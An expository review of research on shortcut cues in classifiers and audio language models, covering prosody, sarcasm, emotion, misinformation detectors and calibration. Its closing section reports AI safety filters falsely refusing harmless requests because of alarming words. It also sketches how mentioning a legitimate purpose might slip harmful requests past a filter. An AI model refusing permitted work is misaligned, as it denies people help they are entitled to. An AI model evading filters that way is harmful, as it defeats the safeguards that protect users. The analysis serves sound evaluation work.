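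The second input clearly helps, but prosody may not be the reason. Whisper was trained to recognise words, so its activations may help GPT-2 correct errors in the transcript. Wagner and colleagues also averaged those activations over the whole utterance, which could blur a brief rise in pitch at the end. To simulate missing audio, they added 500,000 training examples with only text. On complete inputs, this left the error rate almost unchanged with Whisper and lowered it from 9.3% to 9.0% with a different audio encoder.

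Another option is to use the audio only when the text is ambiguous. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Speech Intention Understanding in a Head-final Language*, did this for Korean, where the same sentence can mean "Are you going slowly?", "I'm going slowly" or "Go slowly", depending on the intonation at the end. A text classifier either decides the type of utterance or labels it as dependent on intonation, and a second classifier uses the recording only for utterances with that label.

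On 2,000 test utterances, this staged system was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% when using audio and text for every utterance, 57.2% for text alone and 50.0% for audio alone. It took 10 seconds per 1,000 utterances instead of three and a half minutes. With many more training texts, however, text alone reached 75.7% and the staged system 75.6%, so the audio no longer improved accuracy.

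The first stage is a weak point. In validation, the text classifier recognised only 194 of 320 intonation-dependent sentences and labelled 81 of the others as statements. The second classifier never receives the recordings of those 81, however clear the intonation. A request system built this way could classify "You're closing the window" as an observation from its words alone. Cho and colleagues designed the system mainly to save computation. The text classifier is the wrong component to decide when to use the recording if the purpose is to compensate for a shortcut in the text.

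The system may already have prosodic information, which is worth checking before adding prosody as a separate input. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) examines end-of-turn detection. Hand-designed prosodic features added 0.053 bits of information to a basic description of the sound, but only 0.021 bits to the activations after one stage of a speech recogniser's encoder. Part of the gain remained when the researchers shifted the features in time so that they no longer lined up with the end of the turn. That part must have come from recognising the speaker instead of the timing. The request classifier could learn the same kind of shortcut if a few volunteers had recorded most of the requests.

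## Checking that the model uses the voice

Suppose that adding the recordings raises the request classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 91%. The gain need not come from prosody. A speech encoder's activations carry the words too, so the audio can supply a "please" that the speech recogniser missed. They also carry the speaker's identity and the length of the utterance, either of which could predict the label. To attribute the gain to prosody, we have to change the prosody and keep everything else the same.

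### Four versions of each utterance

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, did this for sarcasm. They used 690 English utterances, half of them sarcastic, and 3,960 Mandarin ones, of which 11.4% were sarcastic. Each utterance came in four versions:

| Version | Words | Pitch and loudness | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clear | Natural | No change |
| Words kept | Clear | Flattened | Held pitch at its median and evened out the loudness |
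| Prosody kept | Mostly unintelligible | Natural pitch | Replaced the changing part of the sound that distinguishes vowels and consonants with a fixed one |
| Neutralised | Mostly unintelligible | Flattened | Combined both changes |

Because pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, the researchers halved the pitch movements in that language instead of removing them. Timing and pauses stayed the same in every version.

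Their main model was Qwen3-Omni, an openly available language model that accepts sound. They asked it whether the speaker was sarcastic, yes or no, and scored each utterance by the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They compared versions by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sarcastic utterance scores higher than a randomly chosen sincere one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Under the pure "please" rule, a random request scores higher than a random other utterance in 76% of pairs and ties in 23%, so the AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875.

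AUROC depends only on how the classifier's scores rank the utterances. A classifier that outputs "no" for every utterance can still have an AUROC of 1 if it scores every sarcastic utterance higher than every sincere one.

| Qwen3-Omni, AUROC | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.734 | 0.775 |
| Words kept | 0.688 | 0.669 |
| Prosody kept | 0.549 | 0.370 |
| Neutralised | 0.471 | 0.343 |
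| Words kept minus prosody kept | 0.139 | 0.299 |
| The same difference, balanced for duration | 0.148 | 0.135 |

The AUROC of 0.343 is odd because a model given neither words nor pitch movement should score about 0.5. This one ranked sincere lines above sarcastic ones, probably because of duration. The sarcastic English lines lasted 5.77 seconds on average and the others 4.45, so duration alone gives an AUROC of 0.660. On unintelligible speech, Qwen3-Omni gave lower scores to longer clips (a correlation of −0.72). Scoring the lines by how short they are would give an AUROC of 0.340, almost exactly the model's result.

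To remove this effect, Sun and colleagues sorted the utterances into five groups by length and weighted them so that sarcastic and sincere utterances counted equally within each group. In a group with 60 sarcastic and 40 sincere lines, each sarcastic line would count two thirds as much as each sincere one. The advantage of words over prosody fell by more than half in English, to 0.135 (95% interval 0.094 to 0.210), but hardly changed in Mandarin, at 0.148 (0.103 to 0.193). Both advantages also remained when the team replaced the flattened recordings with a speech synthesiser reading the transcripts in a neutral voice.

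So the words alone helped the model more than the prosody alone. Comparing the original with the version that kept the words tests whether the model also used prosody in ordinary speech, where it has both. In English, flattening the voice lowered the score by 0.106, and by 0.090 when Sun and colleagues compared only utterances by the same speaker. Flattening also made the words harder to recognise, but the synthetic readings were clearer than the originals and still scored 0.088 lower. Qwen3-Omni therefore seems to have used the delivery of the English lines. In Mandarin, the score fell by 0.046, but by only 0.006 within the same conversation, so most of the drop came from differences between conversations.

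### Scores that move without changing the answer

The same experiment shows why a change in the output is weak evidence that a model uses the voice well. Natural pitch raised the score for "sarcastic" in 74.8% of the Mandarin utterances and 82.5% of the English ones, compared with the neutralised version, but the model still answered "no" for every utterance in both versions.

A lower threshold would have changed some answers, but would not have helped much. If the model were hearing sarcasm in the pitch, the scores of sarcastic utterances should have risen more than those of sincere ones. Ranking the utterances by the size of the rise gave an AUROC of only 0.566 in Mandarin and 0.524 in English. The pitch moved the scores, and moved them about equally for both labels. (It would help to know whether people can hear sarcasm in these altered recordings. Two experts judged the sound quality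 acceptable, which is a different question.)

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model relies more on prosody when it has less other information. Without the preceding dialogue, natural pitch shifted the scores more, but it did not reliably contribute more to telling sarcasm from sincerity. The estimates within conversations and within speakers were both compatible with zero.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, found a related gap between what a model can detect and what it uses to decide. They tested audio models as judges of voice assistants. Each item had one sentence spoken with two different emotions, and two replies, each suited to one of the emotions. A judge that uses only the words would be right half the time. Gemini-3-Pro picked the better reply 65.3% of the time when it heard one recording, and correctly matched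 the recordings to the replies 91.0% of the time when it heard both.

If the errors on the two recordings were independent, the extra evidence from a second recording would raise accuracy from 65% to only about 71%. More likely, the model is often biased toward one of the replies regardless of how the speaker sounds. That bias cancels out in matching, but it can outweigh the voice when there is only one recording. Miller and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. On items where Gemini-3-Pro correctly named the emotion, and chose the right reply when given the emotion in writing, it still chose the wrong reply from the recording 26% of the time.

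Seven students also found the single recordings hard, scoring between 54% and 72%, so a score of 65.3% is within the human range. Four of the students scored 88% to 94% on longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated. No model did clearly better than chance on single recordings. Without the students' scores, we might have blamed the models equally for both results.

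### Emotion in the words and in the voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark built to separate the emotion in the words from the emotion in the voice. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions cover four situations: neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that agree, words and voice that conflict (as in sarcasm), and wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. The researchers tested six models, one of them on text only.

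Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because a model that always answers "neutral" gets every neutral clip right. The researchers therefore computed the accuracy a model would reach if it kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to clips at random. If the model gives answer i in a share pᵢ of cases, and i is correct in a share qᵢ, this baseline is Σ pᵢqᵢ. The baselines are in brackets.

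| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, sound only | 34.0% (10.9) | 29.3% (11.3) | 34.9% (12.8) |
| Neutral words, sound and transcript | 19.8% (11.8) | 25.3% (11.8) | 41.7% (12.9) |
| Words and voice agree, sound only | 36.6% (14.1) | 42.4% (15.8) | 37.6% (16.9) |
| Words and voice conflict, sound only | 38.5% (29.5) | 37.4% (26.7) | 36.9% (22.5) |
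| Sounds without words | 22.7% (11.4) | 21.0% (12.6) | 15.7% (9.3) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe instead of listening. The clearest support is that Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when a transcript was added to the same recordings. The transcript contained no emotion and shifted the model's answers towards "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so the drop does not happen in every model.

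The first row counts against the strong form of the conclusion. The words there are neutral, so a model that only transcribed could not beat its baseline. These three beat theirs by 18 to 23 points, so they used some information from the voice, though not much. On sounds without words, the five models that could take audio scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, above their baselines but below the 32.6% for always giving the most common answer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

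In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the transcripts of the neutral sentences. This score is uninformative because "neutral" was always the right answer and the model's baseline was also 96.6%.

### Prosody that the model encodes and does not use

A wrong answer could mean that the model lost the prosody when encoding the audio, misinterpreted it, or represented it correctly but ignored it. To distinguish these cases, *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) examined the internal representations of four audio models, using recordings of the same or nearly the same words spoken as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions.

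The internal signal was measured by applying the model's output step to its intermediate activations, which gives a provisional answer at every layer. Use of the voice was measured by comparing the model's answers on three inputs: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written note such as "this is a question". If a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 40% from the recording and 80% with the note, the voice gives a third of the improvement that the note gives.

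In seven of eleven combinations of model and data set, the activations distinguished the categories well but the answers reflected only part of the difference. When telling questions from statements, three models recovered 30% to 36% of the range. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered none of it and answered "statement" to every recording, although a linear probe could perfectly separate its activations for the two categories. Among the exceptions, Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92% on one set of acted emotions, while Phi-4-multimodal had mostly lost the information about emotion before the signal reached its language model.

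As the probes for verb tense showed, information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer. Peng and Nuchged therefore changed the activations directly. They calculated the average difference in activations between angry and neutral clips at one late layer, then added a multiple of it to the activations from which the model produces its answer. This raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni labelled "angry" from 36.6% to 100%. Replacing the activations with those from a recording of the opposite category also moved the answer in the expected direction, as did adjusting a few dozen selected internal features.

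These results show that the direction controls the answer, but not that the model recovered information from the audio. Every clip gets the same push regardless of how it sounds, and a large enough push would make the model answer "angry" every time, which would also give 100%. Peng and Nuchged report that some neutral clips switched to "angry", and they call the effect a bias towards one answer. A stricter test would choose the size of the push on one set of clips and measure accuracy on both categories in another. The push might well pass that test where the activations already rank the clips correctly, since the problem would then be mostly a badly placed threshold. The sarcasm scores above showed little correct ranking to exploit.

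### Do the words suppress the sound?

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) offer a second account in *Who Wins the Conflict?*. They gave two models a written sentence and a spoken one that contradicted it, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and "Open stations are shown in normal font", and had them choose between the two. The models mostly chose the text, though for Qwen2-Audio this depended on the order. It chose the text about 70% of the time when the text came last, and about half the time when the recording came last.

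The researchers then identified a text circuit and an audio circuit, the sets of components that most affected the answer when the researchers flipped the fact in the text or in the recording, respectively. For conflicts between adjectives, replacing the text circuit's activations with average values raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 33% to 82% in Qwen2-Audio and from 37% to 92% in Ultravox. They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio.

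The experiment shows that the spoken information was still there. The text may have suppressed it, but the result would look the same if the text merely outweighed it. In the request example, the absence of "please" counts 4.75 to 1 against a request, and a voice that is right 75% of the time counts 3 to 1 in favour. The model would therefore follow the words even if nothing had weakened the voice, and would follow the voice if the words were removed. To show suppression, the researchers would have to find that the audio signal gets smaller when conflicting text is present.

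Deleting the circuit damages the model's command of language, so it doesn't work as a repair. Cho and colleagues instead ran each input twice, copying the audio activations from later layers of the first run into earlier layers of the second. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. They treat 50% as the balanced outcome. The main limit for our purposes is that the conflicts concerned spoken facts, and Cho and colleagues note that they did not test emotion or prosody.

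### Training a model to use the voice

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces VoxParadox, 2,000 synthetic recordings in which the words misdescribe the voice. For example, an elderly voice says that it belongs to a child, or a voice with falling pitch says that its pitch is rising. On average, twelve models gave the right answer 15.3% of the time and the answer stated in the words 64.3% of the time. When the researchers played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 38.8%, so the model could detect more from the voice than its earlier answers had shown.

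The repair first adds a small network that mixes several of the encoder's layers, with weights that depend on the question. This helps because encoders trained for speech recognition tend to lose details of the voice in their later layers. After fine-tuning with this network, a further round of training rewards the model for preferring the right option to a wrong one. None of the training used VoxParadox.

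| Accuracy on VoxParadox | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.4% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuned without the mixer | 34.8% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the mixer | 60.0% | 68.7% |
| Preference training added | 65.2% | 72.3% |

Fine-tuning alone improved scores substantially, access to earlier layers added about as much again, and preference training added only a few points. On a separate benchmark of questions about voices, Audio Flamingo 3 improved from 37.7% to 54.8% and Qwen2-Audio from 34.4% to 63.3%, so the models had learned to use the voice as well as to rely less on the words. Their general speech understanding did not get much worse.

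Poor recognition of intonation, which matters for requests, is not visible in the average score. Qwen2-Audio scored 96% to 100% on comparing pitch, volume, speed and vocal range between clips, but only 27.5% on recognising the intonation of a sentence. Audio Flamingo 3's intonation score rose from 34% to 47%. Pang and colleagues point out that a test in which words and voice contradict each other cannot replace one on natural speech, where they usually agree.

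### When the voice is the shortcut

A model can use prosody and still take a shortcut. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni detect sarcasm in lines from English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. Adding the recording to the transcript improved the F1 score, which combines the share of sarcastic lines that a model finds with the share of its "sarcastic" answers that are right. But F1 can rise just because a model answers "sarcastic" more often. When half the lines are sarcastic, answering "sarcastic" every time gives an F1 of 67%.

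Much of the improvement was of this kind. For Qwen3-Omni in English, adding sound turned 9.8% of all lines into new false alarms and saved 7.5% from being missed, so accuracy fell slightly. In Mandarin the figures were 8.6% and 9.7%. (The abstract states that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm, which these figures contradict.)

The researchers then compared the sincere lines that had become false alarms with those the models still classified correctly. The false alarms had higher pitch and either more pauses or more irregular ones. Real sarcasm sounded different. In English it was lower in pitch, longer and louder at its peaks, and in Mandarin it had more rises and falls and more total pause time. The models seemed to be reacting to expressive speech in general.

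To test this, Chen and colleagues took other sincere lines that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The models called 19% to 41% of the edited Mandarin lines sarcastic, and 34% to 61% of the English ones. Qwen3-Omni had the highest rate, when it was given a transcript and a recording filtered to remove the words. The same edits misled Gemini 3 Flash much less often, in 5% to 17% of cases.

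These rates are somewhat inflated because the models had classified all of the selected lines correctly, so any disturbance, including the processing itself, could only add errors. Running the lines through the same software without changing pitch or pauses would measure the effect of processing, and lowering the pitch by 8.8% would show whether the direction of the change matters. Edits in the opposite direction corrected 30% to 56% of the original false alarms, but the models had misclassified all of those lines, so any disturbance could only reduce errors.

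The equivalent shortcut for a request classifier would be to treat every energetic or rising utterance as a request. A classifier that did this would pass a test of whether it uses prosody but would still misclassify an excited remark about the weather.

### Separating timing from speaker identity

Prosodic features can also identify the speaker. The end-of-turn study *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* includes a good control for this, based on the speaker's average pitch. Average pitch hardly changes within a turn, so it cannot show when the turn ends. It can still help a detector if people with higher voices tend to take shorter turns, because a larger share of a short turn is close to its end.

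The control shifts the prosodic features by a random amount of time within each utterance, wrapping the end round to the beginning. The speaker's average pitch and range stay the same, but a fall in pitch no longer coincides with the end of the turn. Subtracting the gain from shifted features leaves the gain that depends on timing. The researchers did this with a logistic regression and with a small neural network:

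| Detector and input | Gain in AUROC from adding prosody | Part that depends on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, basic sound features | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| Logistic regression, encoder's final layer | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Neural network, basic sound features | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| Neural network, encoder's final layer | 0.006 | 0.006 |

On basic sound features, nearly all of the gain came from real timing. At the final layer, three quarters of the logistic regression's small gain remained with shifted features, which the researchers attribute to speaker identity. Giving every moment the utterance's average prosody produced the same small gain. On a public collection of conversations, prosody appeared to add 0.046 to an early layer of the Whisper encoder, but only 0.001 of that depended on timing.

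The speaker explanation does not fit the neural network's result, because the network's whole gain at the final layer depended on timing. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* treats the network as the more trustworthy detector when only the network shows an effect, so the speaker explanation is well supported only for the simpler detector. Both controls also preserve anything else that stays constant through an utterance, such as the microphone or the mood of the call. In either case, a gain of 0.006 is too small to justify a separate set of prosodic features.

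### A checklist for a classifier with two signals

For the request classifier, these experiments suggest the following order of work:

1. **Test the dull explanations first.** Train one classifier on duration alone, one on speaker identity alone and one on corrected transcripts. Any gain from audio has to exceed what these can explain.
2. **Record the same words with different intentions.** Have each speaker say "You're closing the window" as an observation and as an order, and have listeners label the recordings without knowing which is which. A classifier that uses only the words gets half of them right. Present the recordings singly, as the classifier will meet them in use.
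3. **Make the four versions of ordinary utterances.** Remove "please" from the sound as well as from the transcript. Run a speech recogniser and a pitch tracker on the results to confirm that each edit removed what it should and little else, and make at least one version by a second method.
4. **Include a sham edit.** Pass the recordings through the same software without changing anything, and subtract that effect.
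5. **Report scores, ranking and decisions separately.** Give the shift in the score, the AUROC of that shift and the number of changed answers, with false alarms and misses side by side. Choose the threshold on other data.
6. **Hold length and speaker constant.** Balance the labels within narrow ranges of duration, compare utterances by the same speaker, and keep the speakers in the test out of the training data. If the prosodic features vary over time, shift them and see how much of the gain remains.
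7. **Change the prosody without changing the intention.** Raise and lower the pitch of remarks that are clearly not requests, and of requests too. A classifier that follows a stereotype will move in the same direction for both.
8. **Let the two signals disagree.** Use "He never says please" in a flat voice and an unmistakable order without the word. If the model takes a transcript and a recording together, try both orders.
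9. **Add retrained removal.** Train a second classifier on the altered recordings, to check whether the first one failed only because they sounded unfamiliar.
10. **Repeat the main comparison on unaltered human speech.** Miller and colleagues replaced their synthetic voices with real ones and found closely similar patterns of success and failure, but that needs checking for each new task.

Even if the classifier passes, the voice can make up for a missing "please" only if prosody predicts the label accurately enough on utterances without the word.

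## What the tests say about performance on new data

Deleting "please" from every utterance shows how well a classifier performs without the word. In new data, the word might only become rarer, it might come to indicate the opposite class, or someone who knows the classifier responds to it might add it on purpose. A removal test is much less informative about these cases.

### Four ways a cue can change

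Suppose that requests and other utterances stay equally common. The pure "please" rule is right about requests that contain the word and other utterances that lack it, so

accuracy = ½ [P("please" | request) + 1 − P("please" | other)]

On the original data this is ½ (0.80 + 0.95), or 87.5%. The last column of the table is for a classifier that also uses a prosodic signal, which is right 85% of the time, with weights learned from the original data. It labels anything containing "please" as a request and uses the prosodic signal when the word is absent.

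| Change | "Please" in requests | "Please" in others | Accuracy, word only | Accuracy, word and voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| Becomes rarer | 20% | 5% | 57.5% | 84.4% |
| Disappears | 0% | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| Reverses | 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 51.4% |
| Someone adds it to every non-request | 80% | 100% | 40% | 48.5% |

For example, when the word becomes rarer, the combined classifier gets 88% of the requests right (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.85) and 81% of the other utterances right (0.95 × 0.85), for an average of 84.4%.

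The voice makes up for most of the loss when the word is missing. It helps much less when the word is present and misleading, because "please" favors a request by 16 to 1 and the voice counts against one by only 5.7 to 1. In the reversed case, a classifier that used only the voice would score 85%. One retrained on the reversed data would return to 88.9%, because the word is as informative as before but now indicates the opposite class.

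### What a removal test can predict

The removal test predicts the second change best because it creates the same condition, but even that prediction is approximate. Deleting "please" leaves "Close the door", but people who never meant to say "please" may phrase the request differently, as with the "I need X" that Chalfoun and colleagues recorded.

If the word becomes rarer or reverses, we can estimate the new accuracy from the four groups formed by the word and the label:

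accuracy = ½ [a·A₁ + (1 − a)·A₂ + b·A₃ + (1 − b)·A₄]

A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies on requests with and without the word, and A₃ and A₄ are the accuracies on other utterances with and without it. In the new data, a is the share of requests that contain the word, and b is the share of other utterances that do. This assumes that the groups change only in size and that the utterances within each group stay much the same.

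The main weakness of the estimate is A₃, the accuracy on non-requests with "please". This group makes up 2.5% of the original data but 40% after the reversal. The test set has only 25 such utterances, so A₃ could be off by 20 points, which would put the estimate off by 8 points. A test set with the pairing reversed needs many more of these utterances.

Deliberate insertion needs a separate test, in which we add the word to non-requests in several positions and wordings. Someone trying to fool the classifier will keep the version that works, so the average success rate understates the risk. We should instead report the share of utterances for which at least one version works. If each of five versions worked 20% of the time, independently of the others, that share would be 67%.

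### Reversed cues in misinformation detection

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the reversal test to misinformation detectors. They used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to rewrite the texts in 16 data sets with a chosen property, such as a formal or informal tone. In training, one tone always went with true texts and the other with false ones. The test reversed this pairing, so a rule based only on tone would score 0%.

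| Detector, average over 16 data sets | Ordinary test | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, a later model of the same type | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| CATCH, designed to resist such cues | 78.2% | 17.0% | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3, prompted without training | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

The trained detectors had evidently learned the planted cue and little else. This is close to a worst case, because the training data contained no exceptions to the cue that could have made the detectors use other features. Training changed only a small classifier on top of the frozen BERT and DeBERTa networks, so the networks' activations must still have contained the information that gave 78% to 80% in the ordinary test.

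The experiment by Wan and colleagues doesn't confirm their suggestion that prompted language models resist shortcuts because they capture deeper meaning. Nobody had trained those models on the planted cue. Their accuracy was also not far above chance to begin with, and random guessing would have been just as stable.

Accuracy fell to 0% in a few tests that used naturally occurring cues instead of planted ones. On true and false statements made from a question-answering data set, DeBERTa went from 46.7% to 0% when the link between writing style and truth was reversed. That test set was probably lopsided, so the averages for planted cues are better evidence. Four trained detectors normally score 53% to 66% on these statements, but after training on a random sample they scored from 47% to 100% on this test set.

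The study also tested a repair in which a language model rewrote every text before both training and testing. Paraphrasing raised BERT's score from 7.0% to 63.4% when the cue was word choice, but only from 9.1% to 14.7% when the cue was sentiment, presumably because a paraphrase keeps the sentiment. Summarising the texts raised the score for the sentiment cue to 40.0%.

### Words, styles and concepts

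Planted cues can be much subtler than a word. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sorted them into three classes and planted examples of each in reviews and online comments:

- **Occurrence:** the word "honestly", any of 15 similar phrases, or an opening sentence that names a country or a city.
- **Style:** for example, a rewrite in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway.
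- **Concept:** a beer review that also discusses aroma or appearance, or one in which praise for the aroma goes with praise for the feel in the mouth, which is what the classifier has to judge.

Each model was trained on data with the cue, then tested on data with the same pairing of cue and label and on data with that pairing changed. The table shows how many points F1, averaged over the labels, dropped from the first test to the second.

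| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (emotions) | 48 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| Similar phrases (emotions) | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Country or city (emotions) | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Author's style (emotions) | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Aroma or appearance (beer) | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Praise for aroma (beer) | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The Llama models, which are far larger than BERT, usually lost less, but all of them did badly when the cue was an author's style. A larger Llama model could also lose more than a smaller one. When the cue was the word "honestly" in a collection of business reviews, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 56 points and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 4 points. A gap that wide may partly reflect an unlucky training run.

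These drops are larger than they would be if the cue were simply absent, because the cue raises accuracy in one test and lowers it in the other. Reversing the cue lowers the accuracy of the pure "please" rule by 75 points, while deleting it lowers accuracy by 37.5.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none resisted every type. One of them picks out the sentences that justify the label. On the business reviews, it lost less than a point when the shortcut was the country-or-city sentence, which it could leave out. It lost 36 points, slightly more than BERT did, when the shortcut was the author's style, which runs through every sentence and so can't be left out.

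### Do current models still take shortcuts?

Those models are old, and general-purpose models mostly answer questions without training on the task. The evidence on these newer models is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that eight recent models kept much of their performance on MNLI with every noun deleted. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models also rely on links between sentence patterns and topics, and so do worse when a familiar pattern appears with a different topic. The paper calls this explanation speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, whose training data are unknown, and it did not test reasoning models.

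A more recent test uses a question that spread online in February 2026: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should someone who wants a clean car walk or drive? Many models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the distance for seven openly available models and measured how strongly each preferred walking. Six preferred it at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The preference fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount but did not rule out walking.

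The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the correct answer, which was to drive. Its preference between walking and driving followed the same curve, but started less strongly in favor of walking. Someone who tested it only on the original question would have credited it with reasoning that the curve does not support.

Li and colleagues therefore also built 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one question of each pair, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting answer. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that is easy to carry. A model that always gives the cautious answer gets only the first kind right. Selectivity is the difference between the two columns of cautious answers below, and is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the constraint.

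| | Cautious answer when the constraint applies | Cautious answer when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best model matched the human raters, and the five strongest missed a constraint at most 4% of the time. This is good evidence that not all current models just follow the most obvious cue. But nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, and they all applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. They also still had trouble with questions like the car wash one, in which an object has to be at the destination. Across the ten models, 73% of answers to these questions were correct, compared with 92% to 100% for other constraints. The human figure is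 somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to select the test questions.

A separate set of 500 prompts supports the idea that the cue competes with the constraint. On 19 scenarios, each written in three versions, accuracy was 70% when the misleading cue was strong, 76% when it was medium and 84% when it was weak. We don't know whether the models' reliance on such cues comes from correlations in the training data, so "shortcut" describes the behaviour better than its origin. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

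Instructions to think more carefully helped little. Of the twelve combinations of prompt and model that the researchers chose in advance, only one reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised the share of the 500 prompts it answered correctly every time from 66% to 75%, but on the pairs, the same instruction made it apply constraints that were absent more often.

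### Why confidence gives little warning

Ideally, a classifier would become less confident when its cue stopped working. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

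A classifier can be well calibrated on familiar data while relying entirely on one word. Suppose it has learned exactly how well "please" predicts the label, and nothing else. It is 94.1% confident when the word is present and 82.6% confident when it is absent, and its accuracy matches in both cases, so its calibration error on the original data is zero. If the relationship between the word and the labels then reverses, average confidence stays at 87.5% while accuracy falls to 12.5%.

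In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) looked for this pattern in five older language models on eight tasks. They counted an answer as relying on a shortcut if one of its three most influential words was also among the words most strongly associated with that label. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, BERT had the most such answers (67%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11). DeBERTa had fewer such answers (54%) and twice the calibration error (0.22). They conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

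Their data support this only weakly. On a test of question types, BERT had both the most cued answers and by far the worst calibration. The method counts "awesome" as a shortcut in a film review. On film reviews, all five models had calibration errors of 0.44 to 0.47 with F1 scores of 90% or more. With two labels, that would require nearly all their confidences to be close to 50%, which is implausible for trained models. The calculation may instead have used the probability of "positive" as the confidence even when the answer was "negative", which would also distort the result on CoLA.

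The misinformation detectors are better evidence that a classifier's confidence is a poor warning of its errors. Wan and colleagues found that planted cues made most of the trained detectors much worse calibrated, and that the detectors' confidence rose as their accuracy fell.

### False alarms in safety filters

A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful. Such a filter might rely on alarming words. XSTest, a standard test for this problem, contains harmless requests such as "how to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) treats a good score on XSTest as a sign that a filter relies less on keywords. A low rate of false alarms isn't enough to show this, because a filter that lets everything through never raises a false alarm.

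*RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts about biological research. To guard against this mistake, it adds 15 requests that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Its grading of those 15 has the same kind of weakness, because it checks for strong refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of an answer and could miss a polite refusal in unusual words.

Harmless wording can also be the cue. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes false refusals to the harmless wording that remains when the openly harmful words are removed from a harmful training example. In the activations of the models it studied, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to this wording than those they answered. That fits the explanation, but closeness in the activations is evidence that the models encode the cue. Showing that they rely on it would need an intervention.

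*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) fed XSTest requests to filters a tenth at a time. Many filters that give their verdict as the next word raised their harm score abruptly when a short, alarming fragment appeared. A generative filter, which scores how well the whole text fits each label, changed its score more smoothly. A jump at a fragment like "how to kill a" is a mistake only if the score stays high after the rest of the request shows that it is harmless.

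The usual repair is to balance the words in the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter trained on harmful requests paired with 155,769 harmless ones on the same topics, with as much of the same vocabulary as possible. The pairing makes words like "malware" or "firearm" poor cues, but it could create new cues. Each harmless request has one of nine legitimate purposes. If the filter learns to treat any mention of such a purpose as a sign of safety, people could get harmful requests through by mentioning one. An insertion test would check whether the filter relies on this cue.

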